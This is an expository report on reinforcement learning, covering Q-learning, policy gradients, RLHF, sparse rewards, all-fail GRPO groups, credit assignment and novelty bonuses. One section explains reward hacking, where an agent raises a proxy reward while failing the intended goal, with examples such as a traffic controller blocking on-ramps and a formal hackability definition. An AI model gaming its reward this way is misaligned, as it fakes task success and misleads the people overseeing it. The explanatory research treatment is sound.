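# Sparse rewards, partial observability and changing rewards in reinforcement learning

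## How reinforcement learning works and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The system is called the agent, whatever it acts on is its environment, and the reward is a number it receives after each action. Nobody shows the agent a correct answer to copy. In the 2010s researchers used the method to train programs that outplayed people at several Atari video games, and developers now use it to train language models to write software and solve math problems. In each case, somebody has to express what they want as a number, and the agent has to learn how to behave from that number alone.

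### A task with five cells

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

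*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, uses an example small enough to work by hand. The example has a column of five cells, with the middle three numbered 1 to 3 from the top. The agent starts in one of these three and moves up or down one cell at a time. The attempt ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell, the goal, earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

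One complete attempt is an episode, or a rollout. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it usually gives each action a probability in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight down from cell 1 needs three steps to reach the goal, and its return is 0.9² = 0.81. If it first steps down and back up again, it needs five steps and its return drops to 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so discounting favours the shorter route. Without discounting (γ = 1), both moves from cell 2 are worth exactly 1 if the agent acts optimally afterwards, since it can go up and come back without reducing its return. It therefore has no incentive to take the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the last step before the goal is worth anything.

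The value of a state under a policy is the average return the agent gets from that state if it follows that policy. With γ = 0.9, cells 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67 for an agent that flips a coin at every step, and 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for an agent that always goes down. In reinforcement learning, the agent searches for a policy with the highest value without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function in advance, so it has to discover both by acting.

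### Learning values, and learning the policy directly

Q-learning does this by way of values. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

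The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and η is the learning rate, the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth (its reward, plus the discounted value of the best next move) and what the algorithm had estimated. Murphy follows the estimates through a few episodes, with η = 1 and every entry starting at zero:

| | Down from cell 1 | Down from cell 2 | Down from cell 3 |
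|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After episode 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, the agent wanders until it steps from cell 3 into the goal, and only the estimate for that last step changes. In the next episode, the estimate for the step into cell 3 rises because cell 3 now has value. The estimates continue to update backwards from the goal, one cell per episode.

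A table works for five cells. For a video game or a conversation a neural network has to stand in for it, and then, as Murphy notes, Q-learning can become unstable and its estimates can run off to infinity. Policy-gradient methods avoid the detour. The policy is itself a network with adjustable parameters θ (theta), and training changes those parameters so that actions become more likely in proportion to how much better than expected they turned out:

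θ ← θ + η Σ γᵏ⁻¹ (Gₖ − b(sₖ)) ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

The sum runs over the steps k of a rollout. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. Gₖ is the return from step k onwards, and b(sₖ) is a baseline, usually an estimate of the state's value. The factor γᵏ⁻¹ gives later steps somewhat less weight. The update makes an action more likely if its return exceeds the baseline and less likely if it falls short. For the coin-flipping agent in cell 3, stepping down earns 1 against an expected 0.67, so the bracket is +0.33. Stepping up earns 0.34 on average, so the bracket averages −0.33.

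This looks tidy only because the example is one step from the goal. Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 and goes down, up, down, down, down. It reaches the goal, and the return from its second move onwards is 0.73, which is above the baseline of 0.38 for cell 2. So the update makes "up from cell 2" *more* likely, although that move wasted time. The error averages out over many rollouts, because going up from cell 2 leads the coin-flipping agent to a mean return of only 0.15. In a task with thousands of steps, however, this takes a great many rollouts. This difficulty is called credit assignment, which *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes as figuring out "how much certain states and actions contribute to the final reward".

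Both kinds of learning also depend on which actions the agent tries. For example, suppose a Q-learning agent starts in cell 1 with all its estimates at zero, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and goes up when there is a tie. It goes up, earns nothing, starts again and goes up again, so it never reaches the goal. The agent has to explore by trying actions that don't currently look best, but each time it does, it gives up reward it could have earned by exploiting what it has already learned. According to *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Sutton and Barto's standard textbook treats this tension as part of the problem itself rather than of any one algorithm.

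The simplest way to explore is to act at random a fixed fraction of the time, say one step in ten. With two actions, the one with the lower estimate is then chosen 5% of the time, whether the estimates are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. Boltzmann exploration instead makes the probabilities depend on the estimates. In Murphy's comparison, with the temperature set to 1, it chooses the lower action 45% of the time when the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, and almost never when they are 1 and 9.

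### Language models as agents

The same framework applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a rollout is a complete answer or, for a model that uses tools, a complete session of work. In the simplest setup, the model receives one reward, at the end of the rollout. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems, and programmatic verifiers as the sources of this reward. A verifier is a program that runs tests on code, or compares a final answer with the known one, and returns a 1 or a 0.

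For qualities that no such program can check, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to score single answers so that the scores account for the choices. The standard assumption, which Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also adopt, is the Bradley–Terry formula:

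P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being preferred and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, often by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The reward model is only an estimate and is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They measure this drift as KL divergence, which is how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty works if the starting model is already good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study settings with no good starting policy.

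### When the number and the goal come apart

The intended reward would express exactly what the designers want. The proxy reward is the one they train on, such as a score from a reward model, a test suite or a game. Reward hacking, or reward exploitation, means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the intended reward or fails to improve it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a traffic controller whose proxy reward is the mean speed of vehicles, which may learn to have cars block the on-ramps of a highway.

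Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and they gave it for pairs of reward functions. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the first reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under the second. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

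J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return within the set never lowers the true return.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of reward functions is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the proxy omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms has a strictly higher proxy reward and a strictly lower true reward than another.

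This reassurance holds only if the robot chooses its rooms with certainty, whereas neural-network policies generally randomise. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, earning 1 on the second proxy and 1 in true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earning 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but lower in true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable again. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomising policies, a pair is unhackable only if both reward functions rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. The reason is that expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each state and action, since it is the sum of those frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards. If the two reward functions rank policies differently and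 neither is constant, a policy that can shift its visits slightly in any direction can raise one return while lowering the other. This argument works within a small region of policies, so it still holds among policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy.

The theorem concerns what could happen somewhere among all policies, and practically every proxy fails its test, including good ones. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking; training may never reach the offending policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly criticizes the property for leaving open whether the trained policy does well or badly. In an experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and co-workers wrote proxies by hand for nine settings, and training led to hacking in five. Because the researchers built these proxies for the experiment, the fraction is weak evidence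 of how often hacking occurs in ordinary practice.

A newer definition, from *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), applies to training updates. An update from policy π to policy π′ induces reward hacking if the expected return under the proxy rises while the expected return under the intended reward falls. The paper presents this as a complement to the older definition. Suppose a software fault in the column of cells gives a proxy reward of 2 for entering the top cell. An agent in cell 1 that always goes down gets a return of 0.81 under both rewards. An update that makes it always go up raises its proxy return to 2 and lowers its intended return to 0, so that update induces reward hacking. Earlier updates that taught it to go down did not. The two returns often rise together for a long time before the intended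 one collapses, and a definition based on updates can identify when that change happens.

The test still misses cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which uses nearly the same signal, warns that the exploit may be present from the first rollout, so that there is no fall to observe, or that the proxy may rise while the quality of the work stays the same. The broader definition uses the words "fails to serve" to cover such cases. Applying the test also requires measuring the intended return separately from the proxy, and if the designers could do that easily and completely, they would train on that measurement instead.

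### Three assumptions

The methods above make three assumptions about how the reward and the state reach the agent, so even a perfect proxy would not make learning easy.

The first assumption is that the reward is informative often enough for the agent to learn. An agent that starts in cell 1 and chooses its moves by coin flip reaches the goal in one attempt out of four, which is often enough. If it never reached the goal, every entry in the Q-learning table would stay at zero however long it trained.

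Reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent can see the state. In the column, the agent always knows which cell it is in. But a robot in a building might see a door, and Murphy points out that the same view can occur in many places, each requiring a different action. The model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process. The people and programs that give the reward may also see only part of what the agent did.

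Reinforcement learning also assumes that the reward function stays fixed. If the goal moved to the top of the column after the third episode, the estimates of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 would keep leading the agent downwards until enough new experience had overwritten them. A changing reward function is sometimes called "dynamic reward shifting", but this is not a settled technical term. This report uses it to mean that the reward function changes over time, so that the same behaviour earns different rewards at different times, and not the separate practice of adding a constant to every reward.

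## What sparse rewards are and why they stop learning

An agent that chooses its moves by coin flip can find the goal in the column of cells. A reward is sparse when random actions almost never reach it, so the agent receives the same number, usually zero, on almost every step or attempt. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) defines an environment as having sparse rewards if an agent that picks every action with equal probability has almost no chance of getting a reward. Usually the reward is many steps from the start, but a nearby reward can be just as hard to find if it exists for only a few time steps.

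*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the fraction of an environment's transitions (each a state, an action and the state it leads to) that bring more than the usual reward. A task has sparse rewards if its density is above zero but far below 1. The column has six possible moves and one of them enters the goal, so its density is 1/6.

### Delayed, deceptive and unobserved rewards

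A delayed reward comes late but reliably. For example, a chess program that learns only from the results of its games gets each reward after dozens of moves. Every game produces a result, though, and against an equally strong opponent the program wins often enough to learn. The difficulty is working out which moves led to the win.

A deceptive reward arrives early and leads away from the goal. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests its algorithm on an environment with two long sequences of choices, one ending in a reward of 0.25 and the other in a reward of 1. An agent that happens to complete the poorer sequence first has a good reason to keep repeating it. In a harsher environment from *PC-PG* (2020), each correct move gives a reward of −1/H, where H is the number of moves needed, while a wrong move gives 0 and leads to a dead end. The correct moves add up to −1, and completing the sequence earns up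 to 5 at the end. An agent that has never reached the end receives plenty of feedback, but in its experience failing at once gives the highest total reward.

An unobserved reward exists, but the agent never sees it, as when a user is unhappy with an answer and doesn't rate it. Unobserved rewards need different methods from sparse ones because a missing rating gives the agent no information, while a sparse reward of zero correctly indicates that the attempt failed.

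### A lock with 20 choices

The standard example of a sparse reward is the combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a theoretical monograph, uses it to show that simple exploration can fail disastrously. The lock is a chain of positions with two actions in each. One action moves the agent to the next position and the other ends the episode. The agent isn't told which is which, and it gets a reward of 1 only for the correct choice in the last position.

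With 20 positions, an agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. After that many episodes, it still has a 37% chance of having earned nothing. It needs about 3.1 million episodes for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The lock also shows why counting rewarded transitions can mislead, and why the chance that random play succeeds is more useful. One of the lock's 40 moves brings a reward, so the density is 2.5%. A lock with 10 positions has a density of 5%, and random play opens it once in 1,024 episodes on average. The 40-move lock has half that density, but random play opens it 1,024 times less often.

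If a Q-learning agent's estimates all start at zero, the bracket in its update is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0 at every step until the agent receives its first reward. Until then, no estimate changes and all actions remain tied. Choosing the action with the highest estimate and breaking ties at random therefore gives each of the two actions a probability of one half, as does Boltzmann exploration. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe this as a flat function that the agent has no meaningful way to maximize.

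The first success raises the estimate for only the last correct choice, as in the first episode of the column. To raise the estimate for the 19th choice, the agent has to make 19 correct choices by luck, which takes another 524,288 episodes on average. The 18th takes 262,144 more, and so on back to the start. The total is about 2.1 million episodes, half of them spent before the first success. An agent that stored its successful episode and replayed it from the end backwards could skip the episodes after the first success, but replay can't help it reach that success sooner.

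A policy-gradient agent does no better. If it makes the correct choice with probability p in every position, its expected return is p²⁰, which has slope 20p¹⁹. At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.00004, while at p = 0.9 it is 2.7, about 70,000 times steeper. So the agent would learn quickly if it were already good, but when it starts from nothing the gradient is almost zero. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves for a similar chain that the gradient shrinks exponentially with the chain's length, and that many of the higher derivatives do too. The gradient is also near zero when a policy-gradient method reaches a good solution, so its size can't distinguish a policy that has finished learning from one that hasn't begun.

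These slopes are exact averages, but the agent has to estimate the gradient from its rollouts. If every rollout earned zero and the baseline is also zero, the estimate is exactly zero. In practice the baseline comes from a neural network that doesn't start at exactly zero. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) describes how, early in training, this network gives nearly the same value to every action, and the differences between return and baseline are close to zero or mostly noise. The policy may drift, but the drift is unrelated to opening the lock.

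Experimental results match the arithmetic. In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019), PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, never collected any reward on the longer locks. The best-known case in a game is from 2015, when Mnih and co-workers trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on a set of Atari games. DQN did very well on several, but it never scored above zero in 50 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to fetch a key and carry it back to a door before leaving the first room. Catacora Ocana and colleagues report that the best program had reached about 40,000 points on the game by 2021, using methods DQN lacked for finding the first reward.

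### When every rollout in a group fails

A language model has an advantage over the lock-picking agent because its earlier training has already made sensible answers likely. But on hard tasks it can still fail every time, and then the most common training method gives it nothing to learn from.

That method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which appeared in 2024 in the paper on the DeepSeekMath model. It does without a separate network for the baseline. For each task, the model produces a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, and the algorithm compares each rollout with the others:

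Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation. Aᵢ replaces the bracket in the policy-gradient update. If one rollout in eight passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The rollout that passes gets an advantage of +2.65, and each one that fails gets −0.38.

If all eight fail, the mean and the standard deviation are both zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to 0 (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026). *ExTra* (2026) proves that in an all-fail group like this, the reward part of the update has zero gradient whatever the model's parameters are. That leaves only the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the developers use one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) observed this in training. Its dataset contained 190 math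 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either always failed or always solved across 512 rollouts, and the KL term dominated the updates on these problems.

How often this happens depends on the model's success rate on the task, p. If the rollouts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G:

| Success rate on the task | All of 8 rollouts fail | All of 64 rollouts fail |
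|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | practically never |

At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight contains a success in about one visit out of 13. Bigger groups help at 1% but hardly at all at 0.1%, and they take eight times as much computation. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that training stalls when G × p, the expected number of successes in a group, is far below 1 on most tasks. Its training run used 64,000 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt at each step, and the model produced no correct answers to many of the hard prompts for a long stretch of training.

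Groups in which every rollout succeeds also have zero advantage, and at a success rate of 99% they are as common as all-fail groups are at 1%. They waste computation, but the model can already do those tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the all-fail group as the important case for this reason. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with all-fail groups and the model's relative test performance across training checkpoints. The correlation fits the theory, but it would also appear if weak models just failed more often, so it can't establish how much all-fail groups reduce performance.

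Some tasks have a success rate so low that no practical group size would help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) constructs such a task. The model gets a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of length ten around a center, and must write the path from the center to a given endpoint. The task needs almost no world knowledge, and a person could solve it by tracing the path back from the endpoint. Existing training methods failed on it because the model never produced a correct path to learn from.

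### A run on software bugs that stalled

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a failed run in unusual detail. The agent, a language model with 14 billion parameters, had to fix about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in public software repositories. It issued commands in a sealed container. At the end of each episode, the repository's tests ran, and the agent received a reward of 1 if they passed and 0 if they didn't.

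The model rarely fixed anything, so in nearly every group, all the attempts failed. Within 30 training steps, the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. The outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma's technical diagnosis is that a few noisy successes drove the updates, and the run had no KL penalty or other term to keep the policy from narrowing. This is more convincing than Verma's other interpretation, that the model retreated to a short, safe output. That can't be the whole explanation, because a four-token output and a long failed attempt both earn zero.

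Over five more versions, Verma got the run to stop collapsing. The last version stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but its mean reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. By then, Verma had added small rewards for actions such as running commands and changing the code. These rewards removed the groups in which every reward was zero, so the final run had a gradient, but the gradient favored activity over fixing the code, which is a common problem with intermediate rewards. The lack of successes stopped learning directly in the first version, and in the last version it left the agent with nothing better to learn from than the added rewards.

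The same 5% average can also arise in very different ways. If the model had a 5% chance of full success on every task, a group of eight would contain a success about a third of the time. If it always solved 5% of the tasks and never solved the rest, no group would contain both successes and failures, and a binary reward would produce no gradient. Verma notes that the highest rewards at the end came from the same tasks as before, which suggests something closer to the second case. *SCOPE-RL* defines a better measure to watch, the fraction of prompts whose rollouts receive differing rewards.

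Verma limits the conclusion to this setup and doesn't claim that a 14-billion-parameter model is too small for programming. Other results support that caution. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 8 and 9 billion parameters on software bugs and on research questions that required searching. They used 3,200 tasks of each kind and rewards of 0 or 1. Plain GRPO improved the agents by 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points on the benchmarks. The 9-billion-parameter model already solved 53% of the benchmark bugs before training, and the 8-billion-parameter model had first learned the tool formats from examples, so both had more successes to learn from.

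Surprisingly, the smaller agent's success rate on the 1,771 hardest bugs in the training set rose from 0.2% to 6.4%. At the initial rate, 98% of groups of eight would be all-fail groups. Some of the improvement presumably came from skills the agent learned on easier bugs. So an agent learns nothing about a task from an all-fail group, but it may be able to solve that task later if it is learning from other tasks. Verma's agent had little chance of this because it had only 280 tasks and almost no successes.

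### Necessary steps that bring no reward

In the combination lock, the first 19 correct choices are all necessary, but none of them earns a reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts call this property zero-incentive dynamics and argue that it explains more of the difficulty than the rarity of the reward does. They treat the environment as a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are transitions. A bottleneck is a smallest possible set of arrows whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal. It has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its arrows brings more than the usual reward.

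Molinghen and Lenaerts tested the idea in a grid world where four agents have to reach the exits. Colored laser beams block the way. An agent can stand in a beam of its own color so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another color. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earns 1, dying earns -1, and helping a teammate across earns nothing. The researchers trained agents with five algorithms, including HAVEN and MASER, which are designed to discover subgoals and pursue them. Neither did better than a simpler algorithm that earlier work had found unable to complete the task. When they rewarded the crossings, both methods completed it easily. The researchers argue that these methods recognise a subgoal by the return that follows it, so they miss a subgoal that has never led to any return.

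In a further experiment, the researchers added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, in a form that doesn't change which policy is best. They delayed this reward by zero to four steps and kept its amount the same. Averaged over 30 runs, the agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner after the crossing. Most real tasks have much longer delays than four steps.

They also found a case in which a denser reward makes exploration harder. Their map has 101 transitions, three of which lead to the exit. When they closed up to four transitions that brought no reward, the density rose from 2.97% to 3.09%, yet agents moving at random reached the exit less often. The change in density is small and the map was designed to produce this effect, so the example shows that it can happen but not how often.

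Other features of an environment matter too, and Catacora Ocana and colleagues list nine. Some environments contain states that end the episode early, as every wrong choice in the lock does. In others the agent can't undo a mistake, such as falling off a cliff it can't climb. The agent may have to go back the way it came, like the player returning with the key. It may also have to learn several skills, such as swimming and climbing, before any reward arrives, and a neural network can forget how to swim while it learns to climb. Catacora Ocana and colleagues argue for this last effect mainly by reasoning, and Molinghen and Lenaerts point out that the review contains no evidence for it.

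The review does report an experiment on randomness. An agent had to cross a maze of seven rooms to collect a jewel, the only reward in the task, and it received a bonus for transitions it couldn't predict. In the ordinary maze, it learned to collect the jewel in nearly every episode. The researchers then changed the maze so that, a quarter of the time, it repeated the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new one. The agent never collected the jewel in 40,000 episodes and rarely left the first room. The jewel's location and reward were the same in both versions. Each condition had three runs of a single algorithm, so the result is better evidence about that kind of bonus than about exploration in general, but it does show that two equally sparse tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

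### One reward for many decisions

Credit assignment remains a problem even after the agent starts to succeed. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so in a successful ten-turn bug fix it reinforces a pointless detour as much as the useful turns. Verma lists this among the reasons the software-bug run didn't learn. Rollouts can be much longer than ten turns. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on software bugs, and its rollouts averaged 84 turns.

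Sparse rewards also discard information about failed rollouts. Hou and colleagues describe an agent that tried to fix a division-by-zero bug in a software library. It reproduced the error, found the relevant code and made a change that fixed the reported example. The change passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests written for this bug, but it failed the other, so the agent received a reward of zero, the same as if it had done nothing.

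Such errors take more rollouts to average out when a choice has a smaller effect on success. Suppose one choice early in a task raises the chance of success from 10% to 50%. With about nine rollouts per option, the expected difference in success rates is twice its standard error, so the effect begins to stand out from chance. If the choice raises the chance only from 10% to 11%, reaching the same ratio takes about 7,500 rollouts per option. An agent can therefore learn decisive choices quickly from a final reward alone, but it takes far longer to learn the many small choices that make up careful work.

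*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models and argues that the problem gets worse as rollouts grow longer and more complex. Comparing individual steps instead of whole rollouts gives finer information, but *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that estimates for single steps are noisy, and that the amount of noise depends on the situation. Its method therefore adjusts the mix of step and rollout estimates for each decision. In tests on simulated household tasks and online shopping, it had the highest average success rates of the methods compared. It still needs rollouts whose rewards differ, so it can't help an agent that has never succeeded.

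## How agents reach a first success

Developers can make an agent more likely to reach its first reward without changing what the task rewards. They can push the agent toward states it hasn't seen, reuse its failed attempts, start it on easier tasks, or give it part of a solution.

### Bonuses for new states

Random play does badly on the combination lock because it keeps repeating choices that have already failed. An agent that remembered every choice and always headed for the nearest one it hadn't tried would make each wrong choice at most once. It would open a lock with 20 positions within 21 episodes, whereas random play needs about a million.

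A novelty bonus gives a learning agent an incentive to behave like this. The algorithm adds the bonus to the task's own reward at every step, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. Its classic form is

bonus = β / √N(s, a)

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β (beta) sets the scale. An action that the agent has taken once earns β, one it has taken four times earns β/2, and one it has taken 100 times earns β/10. The square root comes from statistics. The error of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable. Q-learning spreads the bonus backwards just as it spreads the value of a goal, and the agent learns to travel to places where it has little experience. (The same behavior earns less as training goes on, which makes the total reward non-stationary.)

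Plain counting fails in a video game, where almost every screen differs in some detail from every earlier one and N is nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a model that gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Write ρ for the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ for the probability of the same screen straight afterwards. If these came from real counts, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations gives

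N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The pseudo-count is 1 if seeing a screen once raises its probability from 1% to 1.98%, and about 50 if it raises the probability only from 50% to 50.5%. Because similar screens share probability, a screen the agent has never seen can still count as partly familiar.

The researchers tested this measure on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. By the end of the trial, the agent had visited the starting position about 140,000 times and the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, but they are enough for calculating a bonus because they grew roughly in step with the real counts and stayed lower for the rarer event.

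They then tested the bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DQN never scored in 50 million frames. In the same number of frames, an agent with the bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

### Prediction error as a measure of novelty

Neural networks make larger errors on inputs unlike those they trained on, so the size of an error can also measure novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) builds a bonus from this with two networks. The first has fixed random parameters and converts each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. Its predictions are close on familiar screens and poor on new ones, and the squared error is the bonus.

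A test on images of handwritten digits supported the idea. The researchers trained the second network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The network's error on new images of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents that received only the bonus, and never the game's score, consistently found more than half of the rooms. They also picked up points along the way, because keys open doors to new rooms. The researchers then trained agents on the bonus and the score together, for about two billion frames in most experiments:

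| Mean final score | PPO without a bonus | With random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in three of the six games. In *Pitfall!*, neither agent ever found a positive reward.

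The bonus explains only part of the progress since DQN. PPO reached about 2,500 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without one. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent making random moves finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, so failing to reach the reward doesn't fully explain why the early programs failed on this game. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added each of several bonuses to the same, stronger version of DQN and tuned each one on the game. The older pseudo-count bonus reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames and matched the newer ones, and every bonus did better than in its original paper. The comparison left out some of the techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with their bonus, so it can't rank the complete methods, but it suggests that the underlying agent matters about as much as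 the choice of bonus.

Seeking novelty also has to lead the agent toward the reward. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The final room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut to reach it, although opening them would earn points at once. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh those points, and the agent rarely came upon the solution. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

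Once the agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and slipping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and survive, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and the agent keeps receiving a bonus for reaching them.

### The noisy television

A novelty bonus can keep rewarding an agent for watching random noise. The standard example is a television showing static in a maze. A corridor that the agent has walked 100 times gives a tenth of its original bonus, but each burst of static is a picture the agent has never seen before, so it gives the full bonus every time and the agent has an incentive to keep watching.

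*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television to a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) says of this experiment that the agent learned to switch channels forever, which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes.

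Other kinds of randomness have the same effect as the television. Burda and colleagues saw this in *Montezuma's Revenge* when they gave an agent a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new one, to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence. At the edge of a room, the agent therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the neighboring room. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms, and its mean score was 400. The agent that never found the jewel in the randomized seven-room maze had the same kind of bonus and faced the same kind of randomness.

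Random network distillation avoids this problem because its second network predicts a fixed function of the present screen. Uncertainty about the next screen adds nothing to the prediction error, which soon falls for the two rooms. But static can keep the error high because it is a new input every time. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time, and the bonus was highest when it watched.

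How much this distraction reduces performance depends on the task. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared PPO with random network distillation against SGCRL, a method that trains the agent to reach a specified goal. In a small environment with a noisy room, the PPO agent spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as the SGCRL agent, even after it had found the goal. Yet the noise reduced the PPO agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL.

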